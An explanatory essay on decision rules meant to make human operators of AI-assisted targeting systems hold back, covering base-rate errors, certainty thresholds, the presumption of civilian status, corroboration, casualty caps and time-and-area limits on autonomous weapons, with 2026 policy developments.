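# Decision rules that induce restraint in human operators of AI-enabled weapons

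## What operators of AI targeting systems decide, and what rules they are given

Armed forces use machine-learning software to find potential targets. The software sorts drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted calls, and picks out objects or people that resemble known targets. A person, called the operator, then approves the strike, carries it out or stops it. Governments and commanders give operators rules in advance about when they may strike, when they must not, and when they have to refer the decision to a superior. A major purpose of these rules is to get operators to hold back when they should, even with a target on the screen and little time to think.

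A learned targeting system is software that learns from data to detect, classify or nominate targets, whether it advises a person or controls a weapon. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) lists several that armies already use to advise people. The United States has the Maven Smart System, Israel has used Lavender and Gospel in Gaza, and Ukraine runs its battlefield sensor data through systems such as Delta.

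### From sensor data to a strike

In an invented example, a drone films a road outside a town. A detection model processes each frame and outputs a box around one vehicle, a label ("rocket launcher") and a confidence score between 0 and 1, say 0.87. An operator can safely read that score as an 87 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if the developers have compared scores with outcomes and found that about 87 of every 100 objects with that score were launchers. Whether that reading is safe also depends on where the developers made the comparison.

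Suppose the model flags 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of ordinary lorries. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 99 flags in 100 would be correct. In a district with 10 launchers and 10,000 lorries, the same model would flag about 9 launchers and 100 lorries, so roughly one flag in twelve would be correct. An operator who knows only the test results will greatly overestimate the chance that a flag in that district is correct.

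Other systems produce lists. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) describes Lavender as a database of people. It combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by score and flags the highest for possible lethal action. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Gospel does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a strike.

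A ranked list has no built-in cutoff, so someone has to choose one, usually not the operator. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to judge each Lavender target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement, a military's instructions on when and how its members may use force. If so, commanders had largely set the cutoff before operators saw any names.

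Back on the road outside the town, four people handle the flagged vehicle. Armies divide the work differently, and in a small drone crew one person may do several of these jobs, but a typical division looks like this:

| Person | What they see | What they decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | The box, label and score, plus other intelligence | Whether the vehicle is what the label suggests, and whether to nominate it as a target |
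| Operator | The nominated target, usually with live video | Whether to approve, carry out or stop this strike under the rules in force |
| Lawyer | The target file and the estimate of civilian harm | What advice to give on lawfulness; the lawyer does not normally approve strikes |
| Commander | Summaries, priorities and the hard cases | Which targets matter, what score is high enough, how much risk to civilians to accept, and who may approve what |

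After someone with the authority approves the strike, the coordinates go to a weapon, and an analyst later assesses the damage. The software mostly shortens the early steps. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With fewer staff, fewer people probably look at a target before it reaches the operator, so more depends on the operator's judgement.

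### Software that advises and weapons that select

Unlike the advisory software discussed so far, autonomous weapons select and engage targets with no further human input after a person activates them. Anti-radar missiles such as the Israeli Harpy have done this for decades. Wood and colleagues describe newer autonomous weapons that use machine learning for the "last mile" of an attack. For example, the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that completes the strike if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

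This difference matters for writing rules because it changes when the operator makes the last decision. With advisory software, the operator can look at a particular vehicle and decline to strike it. With a weapon that selects its own target, the operator chooses the area, the type of target and the moment of launch, and may have no say after that. "Stop if a civilian appears" is a sensible instruction for an operator using advisory software, but an operator who has lost the link to the weapon can't act on it. A rule for that operator has to govern the launch, such as a ban on release into a given area at a given hour, or permission to launch only against radars that are transmitting.

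Wood and colleagues find advisory software more troubling than autonomous "last mile" weapons in one respect, because it lets people hand over the morally heavy work of deciding who might die while they remain, on paper, the ones who decide. Their main worry about the autonomous weapons is reliability, which is also a problem for advisory software. Promoters of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertise that its algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames, but Wood and colleagues point out that this many frames would make less than ten hours of film.

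So the presence of a person settles little. As Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, put it, what matters is whether the person "in the loop" can understand what the system is doing, monitor it as it happens, step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the outcome. An operator who approves every nomination unread meets the formal requirement and none of the others. (How often people do defer to bad advice is an experimental question, and a later section takes it up.)

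### Rules given in advance, and what they rest on

An ex ante rule is one that the operator receives before the situation arises. It marks out when a strike is allowed, when it is forbidden and when the operator must refer it upward. Here is a simple one:

> Do not approve a strike on a vehicle until a source independent of the software has confirmed what the vehicle is.

The same words can rest on three different bases.

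They can state a moral duty. For example, an instructor tells operators that they owe this check to whoever may be in the vehicle, and attaches no penalty. This is a morally grounded rule, which works, if it works at all, through what operators think they owe to other people.

A legislature or ministry can also put the rule into a statute or binding regulation, and an operator who then skips the required check can face prosecution or military punishment.

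The rules can also be command policy. Political or military leaders adopt the second-source check because they want fewer mistakes or less bad publicity, and they apply it through orders and approvals. Policy can be stricter than the law of war. It can also work without relying much on conscience or fear, because a commander can withhold the authority to approve strikes on vehicles that a second source has not confirmed.

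The bases overlap in practice. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order can usually be punished, so a command policy issued as an order is also legally enforceable, and a good instructor will give the moral reason for it too. The differences between them matter under pressure, when a commander who finds the second-source check too slow can drop a command policy overnight but cannot repeal a statute or release the operator from a duty owed to the people in the vehicle. They also matter when a strike will leave no record, because an operator who checks only for fear of punishment then has less reason to check.

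Beneath all of these rules lies the law of war, which binds the operator whatever the local instructions contain. Three of its duties matter most for targeting, and the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out. (The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.)

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct strikes only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives.
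- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

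The confidence score in the example is relevant to part of the first duty and to the verification in the third. It is not relevant to proportionality, because a correctly identified launcher may still be next to an occupied school.

### What counts as restraint

Restraint means not striking. An operator might refrain from striking in three situations, and a rule needs to do something different in each.

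An operator may have reason to hold back from a strike in three kinds of case. First, the strike may be forbidden, as when the vehicle is an ambulance. Second, its lawfulness may be in doubt, as when the operator cannot tell whether the long tubes on a lorry are rockets or drainpipes. A rule for this case has to set how certain the operator must be, through a standard such as "reasonable certainty" or "near certainty". Third, the strike may be lawful but unnecessary, as when the lorry is military but is empty, broken down and no danger to anyone. The law of war will often permit that strike, so any rule that requires the operator to hold back has to come from command policy or morality.

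It would be convenient to measure all this by counting strikes. The trouble is that the count mixes up caution with judgement. Imagine 100 nominated targets, of which 80 are real threats that the rule allows operators to strike and 20 are people or objects that it protects. A strike on one of the 20 is a wrongful engagement, whatever the operator believed. A failure to strike one of the 80 is a missed threat. Three operators work through the same list:

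| Operator | Strikes | Wrongful engagements | Missed threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects half at random | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Examines each target well | 78 | 2 | 4 |

The second operator strikes least and looks the most restrained. This restraint spares ten of the protected, which is a real benefit. But one in five of the second operator's strikes is still wrongful, the same proportion as for the operator who approves everything, and the 40 missed threats may go on to kill people. The third operator strikes far more often than the second and does much better on both kinds of error. A rule that turned the first operator into the second would halve the number of strikes without improving the operator's judgement.

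Strike counts also change for reasons unrelated to operators. The enemy may hide, the weather may worsen, or a commander may raise the score at which the software nominates a target. Showing that a rule produced restraint therefore requires knowing what operators saw when they declined to strike and what was actually there.

### Four kinds of mistaken belief

Many rules for operators are belief-dependent, meaning that how they apply depends on what the operator believes. One example is "Strike only if you are reasonably certain that this is a launcher." An operator who is reasonably certain that a lorry full of drainpipes is a launcher can destroy it without breaking this rule. How much such a rule protects people depends on which of at least four kinds of mistake operators make.

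The most obvious kind of error is about the target, such as mistaking drainpipes for rockets or failing to notice a family in the cab. More sensors and more time can help operators avoid such errors.

Operators can also trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the output when it is right, or more reliable than one's own judgement. People who worry about AI in war tend to worry about automation bias, but algorithm aversion can also kill. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their mistaken judgement. A rule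 telling them to distrust the machine would not have saved anyone on that flight, because restraint in that case required believing its output.

Operators can also make mistakes about the law. An operator may think that a hospital loses all protection the moment a fighter walks in, or that a commander's approval makes any strike lawful. Better imagery does not correct these mistakes, because the operator sees the scene accurately but misjudges what the law allows.

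Finally, the operator may wrongly believe that their side is fighting for a just cause. The law of war deliberately places the same duties on both sides, whether or not their cause is just. Moral philosophers disagree about whether morality does the same. Their disagreement complicates a rule based on what the operator owes to other people, because on some views a soldier fighting an unjust war wrongs even the enemy combatants whom the rule allows them to strike.

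### The position in late 2026

These questions became much more pressing when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), puts US strikes in Iran at 13,500, almost all supported by Maven. It objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, undergo an independent audit and give a public account after grave harm to civilians.

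A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds across a whole force. Many crews were working at once, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets well before the war, so the figure does not show how long an operator looked at each strike. It does show that the system is meant to produce targets in volume. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Other former officials thought that the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

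The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a department summary, the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and comply with the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

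This phrase gives an operator little guidance. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping it from 2012 without resolving its ambiguities. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic, whose argument PRIO (2025) summarises, thinks that phrases of this kind cannot guide anyone until policymakers specify why they want a human involved, what kind of involvement they want and what exactly the policy governs. The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, this exclusion covers software that only nominates targets for people to consider, including Maven, unless Maven counts as part of a weapon.

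The Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would partly close that gap. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it would forbid the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would move that phrase from policy into law without defining it.

It is unclear whether the directive has changed again. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the order, a memorandum known as NSPM-11, gave the department about 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which would put the deadline near 3 September. It also reports that the directive has been updated, but does not make clear whether this was the new revision or an earlier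 one. Until a newer text is public, the 2023 wording is the best guide to what the department asks. The department is also reorganising around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before.

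Trump and President Xi Jinping of China discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and their governments have described the result differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then a narrower one, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That account does not mention military use. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government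 has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's two versions would affect operators very differently. Under the first, a person would have a part in every strike that a machine proposes, though how large a part remains open. The second would require only one person's order to begin the campaign, and the agreement would set no further requirements for the thousands of strikes that followed.

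## Writing the rule: how sure must the operator be?

An order to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't specify how sure an operator must be before approving a strike. Whoever writes the rule has to set that standard. A stricter one generally means fewer wrongful engagements but more missed threats.

A little algebra makes the trade explicit. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, C the loss from striking a civilian, and M the loss from sparing a fighter. An operator who strikes has a 1 − p chance of hitting a civilian, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. An operator who holds fire has a chance p of letting a fighter go, so the expected loss is p × M. Striking does less expected harm when

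(1 − p) × C < p × M

which rearranges to

**p > C / (C + M)**

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Someone who thinks them equally bad should approve any strike with better than even odds. At 4:1 the threshold is 80 per cent, at 19:1 it is 95 per cent, and at 99:1 it is 99 per cent.

Nobody can measure C or M, and no operator will do this calculation with a target on the screen. The formula is more useful in reverse, for comparing the trade-offs that different rules imply. A general who proposes an 80 per cent standard has in effect accepted that killing one civilian by mistake is about as bad as sparing four fighters, and colleagues can ask whether the general really believes that.

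It also explains why one percentage won't suit every target. Suppose an operator who spares a fighter today has an 80 per cent chance of finding him again next week. Holding fire then does only about a fifth as much harm, so a 4:1 ratio becomes 20:1 and the threshold rises from 80 to 95 per cent. The threshold is lower for a man about to fire a mortar, because the operator won't get a second chance to stop him. This fits the "near certainty" that American policy once required for drone strikes away from active battlefields, where waiting was often possible (a later section covers the policy's effects).

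The formula deals only with mistaken identity. Harm to bystanders falls under the separate duty of proportionality.

### The objection to weighing lives

The formula gives a troubling answer when M is large. Suppose a man walking towards a crowded checkpoint might be a bomber, and planners set the loss from sparing a bomber at ten times the loss from killing a civilian. The threshold drops to one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Under this rule, a guard who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the man is a bomber should shoot him, even though he is probably a civilian.

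The legal scholar Adil Haque thinks results like this discredit the whole method, which he calls the "Balancing Approach." *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque 2012) argues that the method ignores the moral differences between killing and letting die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. The guard may let others die by not shooting, which is terrible but, in Haque's view, easier to justify than intentionally killing someone who is probably a civilian. Raising C to reflect this doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough M will outweigh any finite C.

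Haque therefore argues that, whatever the stakes, a soldier must not intentionally kill anyone whom the soldier believes to be a civilian or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Beyond this minimum, the required certainty depends on the harm a mistake would do, but killing counts for more than letting die. For a planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, Haque asks for conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant, except in rare cases.

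He also says soldiers must accept as much risk to themselves as it takes to reach the required certainty, and then take further precautions unless these would endanger the soldiers substantially more than they would protect civilians. Soldiers who can't or won't do this must hold their fire. For an operator at a screen far from the fighting, another hour of watching adds no personal danger. The main drawback is that the target might get away.

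In his book *Law and Morality at War* (2017), Haque turned the account into rules of engagement, which Michael G. Karnavas' *Book Review* reproduces. A soldier may shoot someone only in one of these cases:

- The soldier believes that the person poses an immediate threat to several comrades or several civilians.
- The soldier is very confident that the person poses an immediate threat to the soldier, one comrade or one civilian.
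- The soldier is absolutely convinced that the person is a combatant, even though the person threatens nobody at that moment.

Under Haque's rules, the required confidence rises as the immediate danger falls, much as it does under the formula. The two disagree over cases like the checkpoint, where Haque's rules forbid shooting on a 10 per cent suspicion however large the crowd. Most people on a software-ranked list of suspected fighters pose no immediate threat when the operator reviews them, so Haque's rules would require absolute conviction before the operator attacks them.

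Karnavas, a criminal defence lawyer, admires the argument but doubts that armies would adopt it. He recounts how Marcus Luttrell, a US Navy SEAL, was closing in on a Taliban commander with his four-man team when they met two men and a boy on an Afghan mountainside. The team had no rope to tie up the three, so they had to either kill them or let them go, and they let them go. Taliban fighters then attacked, and nineteen Americans died, sixteen of them aboard a rescue helicopter. Luttrell came to think that letting the three go was the stupidest decision of his life.

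The story shows how much harm a missed threat can do, but it is a weak argument against Haque in particular. By Luttrell's own account, the team's existing rules already forbade shooting unarmed civilians, and any rule that protects civilians will sometimes lead to this kind of harm. Karnavas's other complaint, that soldiers under fire can't be moral philosophers, is fair for a patrol on a mountain. It is weaker for an operator who reviews a list hours before a launch, and weaker still for the staff officer who writes the operator's rule.

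The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan makes a different criticism in *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019). She keeps a minimum threshold but sets it at the preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. She also thinks that giving extra weight to the difference between killing and letting die once the threshold is met counts the same consideration twice. Even if it doesn't, she gives that difference little weight where soldiers owe special duties to protect one another.

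For an operator, the important difference is between what they reasonably believe and what the evidence supports. An operator who is reasonably mistaken about the machine's accuracy could meet Haque's minimum but fail Ferzan's.

### Working through a list of names

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 50 fighters, and a learned targeting system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians. On average it flags 45 fighters and 47.5 civilians, so the chance that a flagged person is a fighter is 45 out of 92.5, or 49 per cent. A flag alone therefore doesn't meet even a "preponderance" standard, if that means more likely than not.

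A second source with the same error rates, perhaps a team on the ground that doesn't know whom the software has flagged, would confirm 40.5 of the 45 fighters and only 2.4 of the 47.5 civilians. The chance that a person identified as a fighter by both sources is one would rise to 94 per cent, which meets an 80 per cent rule but not a 95 per cent one.

That result depends on the two sources' errors being unrelated. If both sources draw on phone records, both may misidentify a civilian who bought a fighter's old phone as a fighter.

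Suppose instead that the second check comes from an analyst who has already seen the software's label, and who confirms 95 per cent of the correct flags and 80 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 42.75 fighters and 38 civilians, so the probability that a person who passes both checks is a fighter is 53 per cent. The target file shows two confirmations in either case, so an operator who takes the analyst for an independent source will believe the probability is 94 per cent.

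Finally, an operator might know that the software finds 90 per cent of fighters but think its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent when it is actually 5. This operator expects the software to flag 9.5 civilians in the town, and so calculates that a flagged person is 83 per cent likely to be a fighter. Under an 80 per cent rule, the operator can honestly approve every name on the list, and the 47.5 civilians actually on it die.

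The 1 per cent figure may have been correct where the developers tested the software, so the operator need not have been careless. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* uses a rifle to show that reliability depends on where a weapon is used and who uses it. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often when the marine using it keeps the breech clean.

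A mistake about the town would have much the same effect. An operator who knows the true error rates but thinks that 200 of the 1,000 residents are fighters will calculate 82 per cent and also approve everyone. Operators can rarely find out themselves how many residents are fighters, so someone has to tell them. The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response strategy, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations before an attack, which would have helped. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

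Watching for longer doesn't help either, unless it reveals evidence that helps distinguish fighters from civilians. The software's flag is informative because a fighter is 18 times as likely as a civilian to be flagged. Seeing someone do something that fighters and civilians do equally often doesn't change the probability that the person is a fighter.

In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul and killed four people. Drones had recorded 95 minutes of footage over three days, which showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars. In its report, the coalition treated this as "access control", a sign of an Islamic State site, and added that a lack of visible weapons would not have been unusual there. Haque, writing in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, objects that ordinary householders open gates too. On his reading of the law,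 attackers must look for evidence that is inconsistent with the target being civilian. The footage contained no such evidence, yet the coalition was more confident after viewing it that the homes were an Islamic State site.

### What the law presumes in doubt

The First Additional Protocol includes a rule for doubtful cases. Attackers must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, and must presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. The treaty does not specify how much doubt brings the rule into play, and Just Security sets out several answers:

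- The Netherlands and Spain apply the rule if there is any doubt.
- France and the United Kingdom require substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and they don't let the rule override the commander's duty to protect troops.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross lets the amount vary with the military value of the target and the likely harm to civilians, which is close to the threshold formula in words.
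- Many military lawyers ask whether a reasonable attacker would have held back.

An operator who was 94 per cent sure of a target, with two independent confirmations, could not approve a strike under the Dutch reading but probably could under the British one. Under the Red Cross reading, the answer would depend on who the person was and how much harm a mistake would cause.

In the same article, Haque makes his minimum standard more specific by requiring that the attacker's reasonable belief rest on a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. He thinks the evidence on the Razzo homes didn't meet that standard.

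For years the Law of War Manual, which sets out the US Defense Department's understanding of the law, said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The department's lawyers feared that such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows, and that it would endanger civilians by encouraging defenders to hide among them. That fear has some basis, because an enemy who knows that doubt prevents a strike has a reason to create doubt.

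In July 2023 the department reversed its position, and decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. One contributor to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from the Lieber Institute at West Point, welcomed the change and noted that leading experts had called the old position a "clear error". Another post in the series, *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, questioned whether "presumption" was the right word and pointed to a footnote that qualifies it.

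In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) compares the old and new versions and concludes that the evidence needed to justify a strike seems to be the same in both. But the new text has the operator start by presuming that a person is a civilian, where the old one set no starting assumption. Voss thinks this starting point may have a psychological effect. The Army already applied the presumption in practice, so some soldiers would have noticed no difference.

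To overcome the presumption, the decision-maker needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military and must use professional judgement that is reasonable in the circumstances. The Manual lists the relevant factors as the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage. These are roughly the factors that make up C and M, but the Manual gives no guidance on how to weigh them. Voss doubts that anyone could fix specific levels of certainty before an operation, because what is reasonable depends so heavily on the circumstances.

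The 2023 text also tells decision-makers to reduce doubt where they can, for example by gathering more imagery or reviewing old targets when new information arrives. If they don't have time, they may act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know. This exception matters more as software shortens the time between finding a target and striking it, because an operator who is always short of time could always rely on it.

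A presumption of civilian status also does not protect people whom the government counts as targets. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the Trump administration had broadened the categories of targets and lowered the level at which officers can authorise lethal force. Both changes can increase the number of strikes even if the Manual stays the same.

### How the types of rule compare

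The town can be used to compare rules roughly. Three of the rules below need extra assumptions, all invented. A third of the flagged fighters and a third of the flagged civilians always have bystanders nearby. Hospitals, schools and other protected sites shelter 10 per cent of the flagged fighters and 40 per cent of the flagged civilians. At night, one district on the edge of town holds 40 of the fighters and only 100 of the civilians.

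| Rule | Civilians struck by mistake | Threats missed, out of 50 | Does it depend on the operator's beliefs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strike everyone the software flags | 47.5 | 5 | No |
| 80 per cent certainty; operator knows the true error rates | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| 80 per cent certainty; operator thinks false alarms are 1 per cent | 47.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Flag plus an independent second source | 2.4 | 9.5 | Only if the operator judges independence |
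| Flag plus an analyst who has seen the label | 38 | 7.3 | Only if the operator judges independence |
| Flag, and no bystanders expected | 31.7 | 20 | Yes, about bystanders |
| Flag, and not at a listed site | 28.5 | 9.5 | Very little |
| Flag, in the edge district at night | 5 | 14 | Not at the moment of the strike |

An operator's mistaken beliefs about the software undermine **certainty standards** more than other rules. The same 80 per cent rule produces either no strikes or 92.5, depending on what the operator believes. An operator with correct beliefs and only the flag to go on misses every fighter in town. The rule's best feature is probably that it gives this operator a strong reason to look for a second source.

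The card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined **positive identification** as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target, which is a looser standard than the name suggests. It does not put a number on that certainty, so two operators with identical evidence can apply it differently. In practice it often also requires someone to observe the target. This prevents some mistakes, such as a strike on a house whose occupants have moved out, but it also prevents strikes on fighters whom nobody can see.

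**The presumption of civilian status** can set a threshold anywhere between the second and third rows of the table, depending on how the operator interprets it. An operator who treats a flag as enough indication of military status will approve everyone flagged, while one who requires better than even odds will approve no one until more evidence arrives.

**Required corroboration** does well here if the second source is independent. The person who writes the rule can name the sources that count, such as "a ground team that has not seen the software's output", so that the operator has to check only whether the report exists, not whether its source is independent. Operators miss 4.5 more fighters than under a flag alone, plus any who leave while they wait for the report.

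**Casualty caps** limit how many bystanders a strike may be expected to kill. American forces have used a similar number to decide which strikes to refer to a higher commander, so exceeding it delayed a strike but did not always prevent it. A cap protects bystanders but not people mistaken for fighters, because the operator counts them as targets and they add nothing to the expected civilian toll. In the table, the cap prevents a third of the mistaken strikes and a third of the correct ones, so the share of strikes that hit civilians doesn't change. A cap also depends on the operator's beliefs about who is nearby, since an operator who doesn't know that a family is in the basement won't count them.

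With **protected-site lists**, the operator only has to compare a location with a list. An operator who wrongly believes that fighters have taken over a listed clinic still can't strike it without a superior's permission. The weakness is that the rule depends on whoever maintains the list. The list won't protect a clinic that opened last month until someone adds it, and an enemy who learns which sites are listed can store weapons in them.

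**Limits on time and area**, unlike the other rules, do not require the operator to believe anything in particular at the moment of the strike. In the edge district, 88 per cent of the software's flags are correct instead of 49 because a much larger share of the people there are fighters, although the software is no better at telling people apart. The rule therefore depends on the planner having been right about who would be in the district that night.

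The formula can put the losses from these options on one scale, with a missed fighter as the unit. At 4:1, the loss is 195 for striking everyone the software flags, 50 for striking nobody, 34 for the area limit and 19 for the independent second source. At 19:1, the loss for the second source is about 55, slightly more than for striking nobody, as expected when the probability is just short of 95 per cent.

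Combining the rules does better. An operator who needs both a second source and a target in the edge district strikes, on average, 32.4 fighters and a quarter of one civilian. More than 99 per cent of the strikes are correct, and the weighted error is only about 22 even at 19:1. The combined rule leaves 17.6 fighters alone, which some commanders would find hard to accept.

### Limits fixed before launch

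Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology has made the fullest case for making decisions in advance. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that requiring a person to control each attack, as groups such as Human Rights Watch want, would be a ban in disguise. He says it would rule out missile defences that navies and armies have used for decades, since these have to fire faster than a person can decide.

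Wood argues that people exercise control through the decisions they make before launch. Some limits on the weapon are physical. A drone with a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Others are settings, such as a timer that deactivates the weapon after an hour, a boundary on a map, or a list of the signatures it may attack. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

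His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can reliably tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. The people who deploy it know this, so they keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it over the fields only at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still out. Without improving the sensors, they have removed most of the objects that could confuse the weapon, as the edge district did for the flagged names.

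Wood argues that a weapon used like this extends its user's will, much as a thermostat does. Someone who forgets about a sick visitor and sets the office too cold is still in control of the thermostat. Likewise, an operator who launches the anti-tank weapon beside a construction site has used a controllable weapon badly.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Wood adds a legal argument. The duty of distinction governs how people use weapons, so the chance that one will hit a bulldozer doesn't make it unlawful everywhere. It doesn't even make every launch near bulldozers unlawful, if destroying the tanks matters enough and no more precise weapon is available. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle that comes from a trial after the Second World War. Fixing limits in advance therefore still leaves the law dependent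 on what somebody believed. (Whether an honest mistake should excuse that person is a question for a later section.)

Wood explicitly assumes that the people who deploy the weapon act in good faith and that it doesn't keep learning after launch. His argument also requires them to predict where civilians will be, which seems to be its weakest point. His example would fail if farmers ploughed at night to avoid daytime shelling. An operator with a video link might notice their headlights, but a timer and a boundary can't respond to them. Wood accepts that longer delays between launch and impact call for more precautions. Where a link exists, it makes sense to use both the time and area limits and an operator who can still stop the strike.

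Planners who set limits hours or days ahead gain time to think and to consult a lawyer. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes that commanders use that time to write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system that will act too fast for them to follow, too slowly for them to stay alert, or in numbers too large to supervise. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later lose the ability to decide.

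The commanders would first work with the system in training, trials and simulation. A simulator would slow down a fast system so that they could examine each step, and speed up an undersea vehicle that does very little for weeks. They would then set out, with expert advice and without time pressure, which actions they authorise in which circumstances, and they would be accountable for the result. After an incident, investigators could compare what happened with what the commanders had authorised.

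Devitt offers this as a method and doesn't specify what any directive should forbid. She also leaves open whether these systems behave predictably enough for the method to work. Another problem with the medical comparison is that a patient who writes a bad directive mostly bears the consequences, while a commander's bad directive harms strangers. That is a reason to have someone outside the chain of command review commanders' directives, even though patients' directives don't need such a review.

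### Whether deciding in advance changes the decision

Both proposals assume that people make better choices when they choose early. Experiments on delegation to machines suggest that this is sometimes true, depending on how people give the machine its instructions.

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) had people play games in which a selfish choice benefited the individual but harmed the group. In the main version, participants chose between their own comfort in a car and the environment. People who programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance cooperated more often than people who decided as they drove. The researchers argue that programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so participants thought more about everyone else. The effect also appeared in a version that didn't involve cars.

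In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), participants could earn more by lying about die rolls, because higher reported rolls paid more. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three-quarters were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules about what to report for each roll. The honest share fell to between 12 and 16 per cent when they only had to set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get the lie they wanted without spelling it out.

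Participants in both studies gave instructions to machines. Neither study tested whether people follow a rule they are given, as an operator must, and no lives were at stake. The results bear more directly on the officer who chooses the score at which software nominates a target, or who sets a weapon's limits before launch. If Köbis and colleagues' finding carries over, that officer should have to write down explicit limits, such as "only vehicles that are transmitting on these frequencies, inside this boundary, before 4 a.m." An instruction to destroy as many launchers as possible while keeping civilian harm low would let the officer accept many civilian deaths without writing down a number.

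## Moral duty or enforceable law: the arguments

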